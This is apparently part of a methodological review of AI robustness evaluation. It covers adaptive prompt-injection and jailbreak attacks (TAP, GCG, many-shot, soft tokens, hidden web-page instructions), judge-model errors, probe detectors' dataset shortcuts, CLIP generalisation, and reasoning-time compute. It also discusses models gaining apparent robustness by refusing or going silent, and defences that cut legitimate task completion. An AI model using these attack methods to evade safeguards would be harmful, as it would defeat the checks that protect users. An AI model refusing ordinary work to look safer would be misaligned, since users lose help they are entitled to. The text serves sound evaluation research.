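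Dhouib and colleagues wrote that a failed optimisation run "is not evidence of adaptive robustness". They left the failed runs out of their results and limited their claims to static attacks.

Their caution is correct, because a reward of zero everywhere is like the flat loss of the classifier that rounds its input. Every candidate gets the same score, so the attack has no way to tell which changes help. Suppose one in 10,000 of an attacker's first attempts would succeed. The probability that 1,000 attempts all fail is (1 − 0.0001)¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 90%. The attacker would see the same zeros whether the defence had no weakness or had one the attacker had not yet found.

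An evaluator can also run the same attack on the undefended model. Static attacks succeed on that model in 39.5% of cases, so an adaptive attack that earns no reward there is not working. Another option is to give partial credit for attempts that come close. Dhouib and colleagues did not try this because they considered changes to PISmith's protocol outside the scope of their work.

Published defences have often failed under proper testing. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) bypassed 12 defences with stronger adaptive attacks. Attack success rates were above 90% for most of the defences, although the original evaluations of most had measured rates near zero.

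### Errors by the judge

TAP does give partial credit. In Hofer and colleagues' experiments, a judge model, GPT-5-mini, scored the agent's first response from 1 to 10 according to how far it seemed to be following the injection. The attack developed the injections with the highest scores and stopped when the average score passed a threshold. AgentDojo then checked what the agent had actually done, such as whether it had sent the email. Hofer and colleagues based their success rates on these checks, so they could also measure how often the judge was right. The first three rows of the table give their figures, and the last two are calculated from them. All are percentages.

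| | Qwen3-4B | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's verdicts that were correct (accuracy) | 53.1 | 85.9 |
| Real successes that the judge recognised (recall) | 100 | 100 |
| Judged successes that were real (precision) | 52.3 | 29.4 |
| Attacks that the judge called successful | 98 | 20 |
| Attacks that really succeeded | 51 | 6 |

For GPT-5, the judge missed no successes, so all its errors were false alarms, which made up 100 − 85.9 = 14.1% of the attacks. False alarms were 70.6% of the judged successes, so the judge labeled 14.1 / 0.706 = 20% of the attacks successful. Only about 6% of the attacks actually succeeded.

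The 85.9% accuracy is less impressive than it sounds, because a judge that always answered "failed" would have been right for 94% of the attacks on GPT-5. Hofer and colleagues say the figure is high largely because most of those attacks fail. On Qwen3-4B, the judge answered "succeeded" almost every time, but only about half of the attacks did succeed.

Reporting this judge's verdicts directly would make GPT-5 look less robust than it is, with an attack success rate of 20% instead of 6%. But the judge also guides the attack, and a false alarm can make a model look more robust than it is by stopping the search at an injection that does not work. About seven in ten judged successes against GPT-5 were false, so its measured rate may be low partly because some searches ended too soon. On Qwen3-4B, the judge labels nearly everything a success, which gives the search little guidance, and the true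 vulnerability could be well above the measured 45%. Hofer and colleagues expect that a better-calibrated judge could make the attack substantially more effective.

Many jailbreak studies have no equivalent of AgentDojo's checks and have to rely on a judge for the final count. In that case,

true success rate of the attack = judged success rate × precision / recall.

A judge's precision matters most when the reported rate of harmful replies is high, and its recall matters most when that rate is low. If a judge labels 4% of replies harmful with a precision of 75% and a recall of 30%, the true rate is 4% × 0.75 / 0.30 = 10%.

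*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four safety judges with human labels on replies from four open models under five kinds of attack. With equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies, the judges did only slightly better on average than a coin flip. This is partly because each model has its own style of writing, and a judge validated on one model's replies can do worse on another's. If a defence changes how a model writes, the judge may miss more harmful replies from the defended model than from the baseline, even though the same judge scores both. However, people labelled only replies that a fifth judge had already flagged as harmful, so the study is better evidence about false alarms than about misses.

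For image classifiers, measured robust accuracy is the true value plus the attack's miss rate. With a judge, the corresponding identity has two more terms:

measured resistance = true resistance + attack misses + judge misses − false alarms.

For a language model, measured resistance is 100% minus the reported attack success rate. This figure can be too high or too low, so it is no longer an upper bound on true resistance.

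Using several judges helps but does not fully solve the problem, because judges can disagree widely. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) attacked three Anthropic models, Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, and counted a jailbreak only if at least four of five judge models, each from a different company, confirmed it. Given the same 6,840 suspected successes, the strictest judge confirmed 20.0% and the most lenient 66.5%.

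The ranking of the models depended on how many judges had to agree. When two votes were enough, Opus 4.8 had a success rate of 9.91% and Fable 5.1 had 9.75%. When four were required, Opus 4.8 had 5.76% and Fable 5.1 had 8.19%. Fable 5 had the lowest rate under every rule.

Franco also read a random sample of replies that all five judges had labeled harmful. About a fifth began with a refusal, a caution or an educational framing, then supplied what the attacker had asked for. Judging replies by their openings alone would count these as failed attacks and overstate robustness. The five judges could not catch every harmful reply either, because they were given only replies that a separate scorer had flagged during the attack.

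### Refusal and inaction

Even with a perfect judge, a model can score well by not replying. Franco separated the attempts that drew some text from those that drew an empty response. For any attack,

success rate = share answered × success rate among answered attempts.

The table compares TAP with a simpler attack that rewords each request once to make it more persuasive. Each attack used the same 7,826 harmful requests for every model. The "Answered" column combines both attacks, and all figures are percentages.

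| | Answered | TAP, all attempts | TAP, answered only | Persuasion, all attempts | Persuasion, answered only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 91.0 | 8.52 | 10.13 | 3.00 | 3.07 |
| Fable 5 | 56.1 | 5.02 | 9.74 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| Fable 5.1 | 76.4 | 8.75 | 12.07 | 7.63 | 9.50 |

Fable 5's apparent robustness advantage over Opus 4.8 under TAP, 3.5 percentage points, came almost entirely from returning text less often. Fable 5 returned text in about 52% of TAP attempts, compared with 84% for Opus 4.8. Among answered attempts, the difference was only 0.4 points.

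Refusal explains the persuasion results much less well. Persuasion succeeded about seven times as often against Opus 4.8 as against Fable 5 over all attempts, and more than four times as often among attempts that the models answered. Most of the difference therefore remains, although Franco's conclusion that conditioning on answers "changes nothing" here is slightly too strong. The figures for Fable 5.1 are harder to compare because Franco attacked it later with a different attacker model.

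It is debatable whether empty responses should count against Fable 5. Every request in this test was harmful, and an attacker who gets an empty response has failed, so 5.02% is the relevant figure for someone deciding which model to deploy. But the empty responses do weaken the claim that Fable 5 is better at recognising disguised harmful requests, since a model that never replied to anything would have an attack success rate of zero.

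The adjusted figures do not show that the two models are equally vulnerable either. Each model's figure covers a different set of prompts, because the models left different ones unanswered. If Fable 5 was silent mainly on the prompts most likely to succeed, its silence prevented successful attacks, and excluding those attempts hides that protection. "Answered" also includes written refusals, so the adjustment removes only one form of refusal. To decide between these readings, an evaluator would need to send both models harmless requests that resemble the harmful ones. If Fable 5 is silent on the harmless requests as often as on the harmful ones, its silence is not a sign that it recognises harm.

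An agent can also get undeserved credit for robustness by doing less. Dhouib and colleagues therefore reported both the attack success rate and how many legitimate tasks the agent completed. One defence they tested, PromptGuard 2, checks each tool's output with a classifier and deletes the whole output if it detects an injection. In AgentDojo, it reduced attack success on Gemma-4-12B from 39.5% to 16.1%, but it also reduced the share of user tasks completed under attack from 64.0% to 42.9%. A test on clean inputs would not have revealed this drop, because when there were no attacks the agent completed 84.5% of tasks with or without the filter.

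In another experiment, they fine-tuned Gemma on fixed example answers and tested it on AgentDyn, a set of longer tasks in which the agent sometimes has to follow legitimate instructions from outside sources. Attack success fell from 53.4% to 1.5%, but completion of ordinary tasks also fell, from 61.7% to 17.5%. Attacks may therefore have failed more often partly because the agent had become worse at acting on anything it read.

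An agent may also fail to carry out an injected instruction because it lacks the ability. Gemma3-4B resisted GCG better than Qwen3-4B, but it also completed fewer ordinary tasks, and Hofer and colleagues suspect that limited ability explains part of its resistance. AgentDojo includes a control that gives the agent the attacker's task as though the user had asked for it. If the agent still cannot do the task, its failure under attack is not evidence of robustness.

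## Can nearness to the training data pass for robustness?

Even with a strong attack and a judge that makes no mistakes, a model may give the right answers only because the test inputs resemble its training data. To test for this, evaluators can keep an entire data source out of training, adjust the model's score for its accuracy on ordinary inputs, or delete the training examples nearest to the test inputs and retrain. Researchers developed these controls mainly to study distribution shift, in which test inputs differ from the training data but are not designed to make the model fail. The results show how much similarity to the training data can add to a score, but they do not measure resistance to an attacker who adapts.

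### Holding out whole sources

Many language models run behind a detector that labels each prompt malicious or benign. One kind of detector that needs little compute is a probe, a small classifier that takes the language model's internal activations as input. Probes usually get near-perfect test scores, but *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) showed that these scores depend heavily on how evaluators split the data.

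The usual method is five-fold cross-validation. The evaluator shuffles all the prompts, divides them into five parts, trains on four and tests on the fifth, then repeats this until each part has been used for testing. Fomin's collection had about 105,000 prompts from 17 datasets, and shuffling puts prompts from every dataset into both training and test parts. Six of the datasets contained only malicious prompts and five only benign ones, so a probe could label prompts from those 11 correctly just by recognising which dataset they came from. For example, every email from the Enron company's archive in the collection is benign, and every prompt from Mosscap, a set of attempts to extract a password, is malicious.

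In leave-one-dataset-out testing, the evaluator removes one dataset from training completely and then tests on it:

LODO_i = Metric(f_{D∖D_i}, D_i)

Here D is the whole collection, D_i is the held-out dataset, and f_{D∖D_i} is the classifier trained on all the others. The evaluator repeats this for every dataset, so 17 datasets require 17 classifiers.

Fomin's main metric was the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen malicious prompt gets a higher score than a randomly chosen benign one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1.

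| Language model under the probe | AUC, cross-validation | AUC, leave-one-dataset-out |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

On Llama-3.1-8B, the drop in AUC to 0.912 means that the probe puts 8.8% of malicious-benign pairs in the wrong order, up from 0.4%, a 22-fold increase.

The fall in accuracy varies a lot between datasets. On Mosscap, the Llama probe's accuracy was 99.5% when other Mosscap prompts were in its training data and 79.4% when none were. On the jayavibhav dataset it fell from 94.5% to 69.1%, and on SafeGuard only from 97.9% to 96.7%. The two figures for each dataset come from different samples, so small differences mean little. About half the prompts in jayavibhav are malicious, so recognising the source does not reveal a prompt's label. The probe must have relied on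 something else peculiar to that dataset.

How much to hold out is a judgement. AdvBench and HarmBench are both collections of plainly harmful requests, so holding out one leaves similar requests in the training data. Fomin also held out whole categories of attack, which removed both datasets at once. Accuracy on harmful requests then fell from 71.1% to 44.6%, while the other categories lost less than four points each. A classifier can therefore be tested on a dataset it has not seen after training on a very similar one. Exact duplicates are a smaller problem of the same kind. Fomin found that 10.5% of the prompts, all of them benign, had an exact copy in another dataset, and expects that removing the copies would, if anything, widen the gap.

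#### Do shortcuts explain the fall?

A natural explanation is that the probe learned to recognise datasets instead of attacks. Fomin found many signs of this. For example, a classifier trained to name the dataset a prompt came from was right 96.6% of the time, compared with 5.6% for random guessing among the 18 original datasets.

To find the features responsible, Fomin used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into many features that are easier to interpret. A feature's retention is

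r_j = min_i (w_j^(−i) / w_j),

where w_j is the feature's weight in the full classifier and w_j^(−i) is its weight when dataset i is missing from training. A value near 1 means that the feature matters about equally whichever dataset is missing. A value near 0 means that its importance came from a single dataset. Of the 50 features with the largest weights on Llama-3.1-8B, 14 had a retention below 0.5, and Fomin classed these as shortcuts. One of them kept only 3% of its weight when jayavibhav was left out. The share of shortcuts was 28% on Llama and 44% on Gemma-3-27B, although on Llama it ranges from 14% to 56% depending on where the threshold is set.

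Fomin then removed the 14 features, and the average AUC barely changed, from 0.867 to 0.866. If the shortcuts had caused the fall, performance on unfamiliar datasets should have improved. Fomin also deleted the 16 directions in activation space that best identify the dataset. Accuracy on held-out datasets dropped by 1.75 points, while deleting 16 random directions made almost no difference. The information that identifies a dataset seems to overlap with what identifies an attack.

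Fomin is therefore right not to claim that shortcuts cause the gap. Removing 14 features may change nothing because other features carry the same dataset-specific information. Alternatively, the probe may have learned real signs of the attacks it saw, and the held-out dataset may contain attacks with different signs. In both cases, cross-validation overstates how well the probe will do on new attacks, but the probe has learned the wrong thing only in the first case.

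Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, tested more directly what probes learn. Their probes were over 98% accurate on prompts like those in training. The researchers then had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, remove the harm from harmful prompts while changing few words, so that "How to make a bomb", for instance, became "How to make a bread". The probes labelled only 8% to 37% of these harmless prompts as benign. When GPT-4o rephrased the same harmless requests in a different style, accuracy recovered to between 83% and 100%. The subject matter was harmless both times, so the probes must have been reacting to the phrasing.

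This is a placebo control applied to the input. They also found that a simple classifier that counts words and short phrases scored above 95% on most of the same datasets, but that is weaker evidence because it shows only that surface patterns are enough for a high score, not that the probes used them.

However, Wang and colleagues trained each probe on just one malicious and one benign dataset, so the probes could easily learn superficial differences between the two. Their Llama-3.1-8B probes detected at most 42% of AdvBench, while Fomin's probe on the same model, trained on 16 other datasets, detected 91%. The variety of training data is probably not the only reason for this gap, because the two studies used different classifiers and Fomin's training data included HarmBench.

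Attempts to close the gap have had modest results. Fomin tried seven standard techniques for making classifiers less dependent on their sources, and the best raised accuracy by 0.7 points. In image classification, *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) found that carefully run ordinary training did as well as any of the specialised methods it tested for coping with unfamiliar kinds of data.

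A later method adds a short instruction after the user's prompt, asking the language model to classify it, and runs the probe at that point. In *Prompted to Discriminate*, David and Fomin (October 2026) found that this raised the AUC on held-out datasets by up to about four points. Asking Llama-3.1-8B to label the prompt "malicious" or "benign" added 3.8 points, and asking it to label the prompt "A" or "B", without saying what the letters meant, added 3.6. An unrelated remark about the ocean added nothing. The gain therefore came from asking the model to classify the prompt, not from telling it what to look for. David and Fomin do not claim that the improved probe detects harmfulness itself.

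Leave-one-dataset-out testing withholds a dataset from the probe but not from the underlying language model, which may have been trained on these public datasets. The test also uses fixed prompts, and Fomin warns that a probe with a small gap may still fail against attacks designed to evade it.

### Adjusting for ordinary accuracy

A model that is better overall will usually be better on unfamiliar inputs too. If a new image classifier beats an old one on unusual photographs, it may be more robust, or it may just be a better classifier.

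Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, separated these possibilities with a quantity called effective robustness:

ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f)).

Here acc₁ is the accuracy of model f on an ordinary test set and acc₂ is its accuracy on a shifted one. The function β gives the accuracy on the shifted set that one would expect from a standard model with the same ordinary accuracy. Researchers estimate β by testing many standard models and fitting a line through the results. The line fits best on a logit scale, where logit(x) = ln(x / (1 − x)), so

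logit(β(x)) = w · logit(x) + b.

Taori and colleagues compare two hypothetical models. Model A scores 80% on the ordinary test and 75% on the shifted one, while model B scores 90% and 76%. B does better on the shifted test, but its score drops by 14 points between the two tests, compared with 5 points for A.

To calculate effective robustness, we also need a line. Suppose w = 1 and b = −ln 2, so the shift halves the odds of a correct answer. An ordinary accuracy of 80% is odds of 4 to 1, and halving them gives 2 to 1, or 66.7%. For 90%, the odds fall from 9 to 1 to 4.5 to 1, or 81.8%.

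| | Ordinary test | Shifted test | Expected on shifted test | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80 | 75 | 66.7 | +8.3 |
| Model B | 90 | 76 | 81.8 | −5.8 |

A is more robust than its ordinary accuracy would suggest, and B is less so.

Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet models. On most of the natural shifts they studied, a model's ordinary accuracy predicted its accuracy on the shifted data very well, and most techniques for improving robustness added little beyond that prediction. The main exception was training on larger and more varied data, but it did not always help. One model trained on 300 million images did slightly worse on shifted data than its ordinary accuracy predicted.

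One of the shifted tests takes a video frame and scores the model on the worst of the nearly identical frames around it. Adversarially trained models had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on this test. But effective robustness can rise because ordinary accuracy has fallen, so Taori and colleagues also calculated relative robustness, which is the accuracy on the shifted test with the technique minus the accuracy without it. A useful technique should score above zero on both measures. Relative robustness averaged −8.5 points for adversarially trained models with the common ResNet-50 design. Adversarial training had made accuracy more stable between frames but lowered it on the difficult frames.

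#### When the models have different training data

Effective robustness compares models fairly only if the ordinary test resembles every model's training data equally closely. This stopped being true with models such as CLIP, which OpenAI trained on 400 million captioned images from the web. CLIP classifies a picture by finding the caption that fits it best, for example "a photo of a dog", and it did far better than earlier models on sketches and other unusual images. Researchers measured its effective robustness using ImageNet as the ordinary test, although CLIP had not been trained on ImageNet.

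Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, showed that the choice of ordinary test set can decide which models seem more robust. They compared models trained on ImageNet with CLIP models trained on YFCC, a collection of captioned photographs. The YFCC models seemed more robust when the ordinary test was ImageNet, but the ImageNet models did when the test set was drawn from YFCC.

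A model scores lower on an ordinary test that does not match its training data. This lowers its expected accuracy on the shifted test, so its actual accuracy looks better by comparison. Suppose a web-trained model scores 55% on the shifted test, 60% on ImageNet, which is unfamiliar, and 75% on a test from its own source. If the shift is expected to halve the odds of a correct answer, the model's expected accuracy is 42.9% based on its ImageNet score and 60% based on its score on the test from its own source. Its effective robustness is therefore +12 points when measured against ImageNet and −5 points when measured against the other test.

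Shi and colleagues corrected for this by using two ordinary tests at once, one from each training source:

logit(β(x, y)) = w_x · logit(x) + w_y · logit(y) + b,

where x and y are the model's accuracies on the two tests. For CLIP models trained on LAION, a public collection of captioned web images, average effective robustness fell from 5.96 points to 0.00. The prediction also became much better. On ImageNet-R, a test set of paintings, toys, cartoons and similar images, ordinary accuracy had accounted for 22% of the variation between models, and the two accuracies together accounted for 98%.

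The LAION models were among those used to fit the equation, so an average close to zero is less surprising. But the correction also worked for models not used in the fit. It reduced the average for a group of LAION models trained by other researchers from 22.6 points to 1.3, although 7.5 points remained on ImageNet-R.

The method requires the evaluator to know what every model was trained on, which rules out most commercial models. It also cannot show how much familiarity contributed. LAION contains many drawings, so a model's accuracy on a LAION test may already reflect practice with drawings. Adjusting for that accuracy makes the comparison fairer, but it leaves open whether the model could recognise a sketch without having seen one in training. Researchers have to train a model without such images to find out.

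### Removing the nearest images

In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) searched LAION and ImageNet's training photographs for near-duplicates of the images in ImageNet-Sketch, a set of about 51,000 drawings of ImageNet's objects. LAION contained near-duplicates of 3.1% of the drawings, compared with 0.04% for ImageNet's training photographs.

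They measured nearness with an embedding, the list of numbers into which a network converts an image. The similarity s of two images is the cosine of the angle between their embeddings, which is 1 when the embeddings point the same way. A test image t is as near to a training set D as its most similar training image:

s(t, D) = max s(t, x), over all x in D.

On this measure, a LAION-trained CLIP model was more accurate on sketches nearer to its training data. It correctly classified 35% of the sketches with a similarity of about 0.38 and up to 69% of those with a similarity close to 1. This correlation alone does not prove that having similar images in the training data helped, because common objects may be both easier to recognise and more frequent on the web.

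To test for cause and effect, they pruned the training data and trained CLIP again from scratch. Deleting everything that resembled a sketch would have required a definition of "sketch", so they used ImageNet as a yardstick:

1. For each test sketch, find the most similar image in ImageNet's training set and note the similarity.
2. Delete every LAION image that is more similar to the sketch than that.
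3. Train CLIP on what remains.

For example, if the ImageNet photograph nearest to a sketch of a teapot has a similarity of 0.6 to it, LAION images with similarities of 0.95 and 0.7 are deleted, and one with a similarity of 0.55 stays. After this is done for every test sketch, LAION is no nearer to any of them than ImageNet is.

This removed 8.3 million of about 201 million images and lowered accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch from 50.2% to 44.8%. The same procedure for ImageNet-R removed 5.7 million images and lowered accuracy from 72.9% to 69.5%. An ImageNet-trained model with the same ordinary accuracy would be expected to score about 14% on ImageNet-Sketch, so the near images accounted for roughly 5 of CLIP's 36 points of advantage. Mayilvahanan and colleagues concluded that similarity to the test could not explain most of CLIP's performance, and that CLIP learned more general features from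 the scale and diversity of its data.

They noted a gap in the argument. The pruning removed sketches of teapots that were close to the test sketch of a teapot, but it left sketches of other things. CLIP might learn from photographs what teapots look like, learn from sketches of violins how drawing changes an object's appearance, and combine the two. Ruling this out would require a classifier that could find every sketch in LAION, and in 2023 they thought "sketch" was too vague a category for a fair test.

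### Removing the whole domain

A year later the same five researchers, with two others, built such a classifier. For *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann et al., 2024), they labelled 19,000 LAION images by hand as natural, rendition or ambiguous, mainly by texture. A natural image keeps fine surface detail, while a rendition, such as a sketch, painting or cartoon, has flat or simplified surfaces. They trained classifiers on these labels and set a threshold strict enough that 98% of the validation images selected for each category belonged there.

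They trained CLIP on the resulting 57 million natural images and compared it with two other CLIP models, one trained on 57 million random LAION images and the other on the natural images with 13 million of them swapped for renditions. The table shows average accuracy in per cent. The cleaned test sets keep only pictures that the classifiers confidently identified as renditions.

| Training images | Natural tests | Rendition tests | Rendition tests, cleaned |
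|---|---|---|---|
| Natural only | 36.9 | 22.0 | 17.8 |
| Random | 37.6 | 40.7 | 39.6 |
| Natural, with 13 million renditions | 37.3 | 40.5 | 40.8 |

When trained without renditions, CLIP lost about half its accuracy on renditions and almost none on natural images. On most of the cleaned rendition tests, the model trained only on natural images was about 0.4 times as accurate as the one trained on a random sample of images, and this ratio changed little for training sets from 4 million to 57 million images.

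The third training set, in the bottom row, serves as a control. The strict filter also discarded ambiguous images, such as photographs with drawn elements, and losing them could have lowered the score. But the third set has no ambiguous images either, and its score on renditions is as high as the random set's, so putting renditions back was enough to restore the accuracy. This does not show that renditions account for all of the random set's score, because they make up 23% of the third set and an estimated 8% to 14% of the random one.

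Mayilvahanan and colleagues reached a different conclusion in 2024, writing that their result "directly challenges" the 2023 study. The earlier experiment had removed the closest renditions from its training data. Mayilvahanan and colleagues ran their new classifiers on that pruned data and still found at least 11 million renditions, most of the roughly 16 million they could confidently identify in the unpruned data.

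The two measurements do not conflict. Deleting the individual training images nearest to the test images lowers CLIP's accuracy by a few points, while deleting all training images in the test's style lowers it by about half. The small loss found in 2023 therefore does not show that CLIP can handle unfamiliar images in general. Both experiments tested whether CLIP's success came from nearness to the training data, but their results differed because one defined "near" as a similar picture and the other as a picture in the same style.

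Even in the 2024 result, CLIP keeps some ability to generalise, since an accuracy of 17.8% is far above chance with hundreds of possible classes. Part of that accuracy could come from renditions that the filter missed. In a separate test, about 5% of the images it selected as natural were not. The result could also overstate the effect of style, because Mayilvahanan and colleagues did not check whether filtering by style also changed which objects appeared in training. If some objects are often drawn but rarely photographed, the natural-only model had less chance to learn them, and some of its drop in accuracy would not be due to style. Its accuracy on natural images barely changed, which suggests that this effect was small, at least for objects that people often photograph.

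### Choosing a measure of nearness

Researchers use several measures, and each one overlooks a different kind of familiarity.

| Measure | An input is near if | What the measure can overlook |
|---|---|---|
| Near-duplicates | The training data contain almost the same item | Anything that is similar but not a copy |
| Nearest-neighbour similarity | At least one training item has a similar embedding | Items that share a style but not a subject |
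| Average similarity between datasets | The datasets are alike overall | A few very close items among many distant ones |
| Mahalanobis distance | It lies close to the centre of the training data, allowing for their spread | Unusual training items far from the centre |
| Domain or source | A classifier or a label puts it in a group that was in training | Differences within the group and likeness between groups |

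Mahalanobis distance measures how far an input lies from the average of the training data, relative to how widely the data spread in that direction. For an input with activations h, it is √((h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ)), where μ is the mean of the training activations and Σ is their covariance matrix. For example, an input 2 units from the mean has a distance of 1 if the data typically vary by 2 units in that direction, but a distance of 4 if they typically vary by 0.5, because a 2-unit difference is then much more unusual.

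Fomin tried this measure as a detector that labels a prompt by whether it lies nearer to the average malicious prompt or the average benign one. On held-out datasets it was 76.0% accurate, compared with 81.8% for the ordinary probe. It did worst on instructions hidden in other text, detecting 34% of the injections in a dataset of emails, while the probe detected 71%. Nearness to the average malicious prompt is therefore a poor way to detect an attack when most of the prompt's text is harmless.

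Average similarity can understate how much sources differ. In Fomin's collection, the average text-embedding similarity of two prompts was 0.635 within a dataset and 0.545 between datasets. Yet a classifier could identify a prompt's dataset from the language model's activations almost every time.

Any measure based on an embedding depends on the network that produced the embedding. Mayilvahanan and colleagues used one CLIP model to decide which images were near and then retrained another. They repeated the similarity calculation with a larger CLIP model and got similar results, with correlations between 0.80 and 0.93 on the six test sets. This shows that model size matters little, but two CLIP models trained on similar data may make the same errors. A different kind of network, or human ratings of a sample of image pairs, would be a more independent check.

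Nearness is even harder to measure for adversarial examples, because an attack can move an image in the embedding used to measure it. A smaller perturbation budget also keeps the attacked image closer to ordinary ones. Domain labels assigned by people don't depend on an embedding, but the result then depends on how people define the domains. For example, the 2024 study put photographs of sculptures with real objects around them in the ambiguous group, and a different rule would have produced a different training set. An evaluator who wants to rule out familiarity should therefore repeat the test with at least two definitions of nearness, one for individual examples and one for whole groups. If a gain survives only the removal of individual examples, as CLIP's did in 2023, familiarity with the group could still explain it.

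## Does longer reasoning make a model harder to attack?

A reasoning model works through a problem in writing before it answers, and its operator can ask for more or less reasoning. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, tested two of OpenAI's first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, without training them on the attacks. In many experiments, attacks succeeded less often as the models reasoned longer, until almost none succeeded. OpenAI (2025), in an announcement of the same title, wrote that the improvement was "solely due to improving inference-time compute".

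Each model had the same weights at every level of compute, so differences in training can't explain differences between levels. This makes the comparison cleaner than most in this field, but it doesn't show that the attacks worked equally well at every level, or why extra reasoning helped.

### Attacker effort against reasoning effort

In the main experiments, the model received a maths problem and a block of text it had been told to ignore. The attacker wrote that text, aiming to make the model answer with 42, the correct answer plus one, or seven times the correct answer. The problems ranged from two-digit addition to the much harder questions in the MATH collection. In a separate browsing task, the attacker hid instructions in a web page.

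Zaremba and colleagues varied the attacker's effort along with the model's reasoning and measured the attack success rate for each combination.

| Attack | How it works | Measure of effort |
|---|---|---|
| Many-shot | Fills the block with examples in which the attacker gets the desired answer | Number of tokens |
| Language model program | A second model writes an attack, learns how the target responded and tries again | Number of attempts, up to 25 |
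| Soft tokens | Gradient descent adjusts the lists of numbers that normally represent tokens | Number of soft tokens or of steps |
| Website injection | The web page tells the model to output a certain word | Number of injections |

More effort by the attacker generally raised the success rate. At a fixed level of effort, more reasoning generally lowered it.

The researchers chose these artificial tasks because real safety policies are ambiguous. A rule against helping with crime leaves borderline cases, and an attacker who finds one may get an answer that the rule arguably permits. Longer reasoning doesn't settle what the rule should have been. In the maths tasks, a simple check shows whether the answer is 42, so grading requires no judgement. The attacker also needs one particular wrong answer, so an ordinary slip in multiplication rarely counts as a successful attack.

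Results were mixed on requests for harmful information. The language model program succeeded within a few attempts at every level of compute. Zaremba and colleagues attribute this to the automatic grader. The program often removed everything harmful from a request, and the grader then compared the harmless reply with the original request. Their example supports this explanation, but they do not report how many of the successes were false alarms. Robustness rose almost steadily with compute against a set of 35 ready-made jailbreaks, scored by the same grader. Those jailbreaks may have kept the harmful intent, which would make the grader more reliable. They may also just have been weaker attacks, because they could not adapt to the model.

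### Did the attacks get weaker?

An attack might succeed by making the model reason less. Short reasoning and successful attacks would then be correlated because the attack caused both, and an operator who asked for more reasoning might not get it. Zaremba and colleagues therefore compared the amount of reasoning with and without attacks. In most cases it hardly changed, and in some it increased. They also built a "think less" attack to shorten the reasoning. It worked well on o1-mini, where it clearly reduced the compute used, and less well on o1-preview. This is a rough positive control, because it shows that their measurements could detect shortened reasoning.

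They also found that, at every requested level of compute except the lowest, attacks succeeded more often on the 5% of cases with the most reasoning than on cases near the median. Asking for more reasoning helped on average, but an unusually long chain of reasoning often meant that the model was stuck in an unproductive loop. Experimenters set the requested level, but the length in a particular case also depends on the problem and the attack.

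This distinction matters for the language model program. Zaremba and colleagues plotted its success against the compute that the target spent on a whole run, which ended at the first success or after 25 attempts. If that figure is a total, the plot is biased. Suppose every attempt uses one unit of compute and reasoning has no effect on robustness. A run that succeeds on the third attempt uses 3 units and a run that never succeeds uses 25, so success would appear to fall as compute rises. Plotting success against the requested level would avoid this. The many-shot results do not have this problem, but many-shot is a fixed attack that does not adapt to a model that reasons longer.

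Soft tokens come closest to the white-box attacks on image classifiers, because the attacker follows a gradient. The attack samples the model's reasoning r on training problems, then looks for soft tokens s that maximise

log p(r | s) + log p(a | s, r),

where a is the attacker's answer (the problem itself is also part of the input). The first term contains one logarithm for every token of reasoning, and the second only a few. As the reasoning grows, a smaller share of the objective concerns the wrong answer, which could make the attack harder to optimise even if the model is no more robust.

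When their length was unlimited, the soft tokens grew to more than 1,000 times the length of ordinary token embeddings, and a modest number of them succeeded almost every time. Zaremba and colleagues then capped their length at the ordinary average. Under the cap, more reasoning improved the defence, although attacks with enough soft tokens still worked quite well. They acknowledged that the cap "introduces additional optimization difficulties" and were less confident that nobody could strengthen this attack. Its failures at high compute could therefore be cases where working soft tokens existed but the attack didn't find them. The success of the unlimited attack doesn't rule this out, because that attack had a much easier task. A better check would adapt the binarization test by planting a working soft token at each level of compute and measuring whether the attack finds it.

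In some experiments, the attack's success rate first rose with compute and only later fell. Zaremba and colleagues think that a model with very little compute cannot carry out the attacker's instructions. For example, it cannot answer with seven times the solution unless it can solve the problem. As an invented illustration, if the chance that the model is able to follow the attack rises from 20% to 90% to 100% over three levels of compute, while the chance that it is willing to falls from 90% to 60% to 5%, multiplying the two gives success rates of 18%, 54% and 5%. If this explanation is right, the low success rate at the first level is due to inability, and comparing only the first and last levels would hide most of the improvement. AgentDojo's control for inability would test this by having the user openly request seven times the answer at each level of compute. The rise should also disappear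 when the attacker's goal is to make the model output 42, which takes no mathematics.

### Forty human testers

Zaremba and colleagues also had forty people attack o1-preview at five levels of compute. The testers tried to get content that broke OpenAI's policies on erotica, illicit behaviour, extremism or self-harm. They did not know which level they were attacking, the levels came in random order, and the testers rotated between batches. Otherwise they might have tried less hard against the levels they expected to be strong.

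The testers continued until they had 20 successful prompts for each level. The experimenters then tried each prompt on the other four levels, so they tested every level with 80 prompts that had succeeded at other levels.

| Level of compute | 1 (lowest) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 (highest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average attempts per success | 11.0 | 16.8 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 22.6 |
| Transferred prompts that succeeded | 36% | 30% | 21% | 20% | 19% |

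Both measures improve with more reasoning, but not steadily. The number of attempts rises between levels 1 and 2, stays flat up to level 4 and rises again at level 5. The success rate of transferred prompts falls until level 3 and then barely changes. Even at the highest level, a tester succeeded about once in 23 attempts, well above the near-zero rates in the maths tasks.

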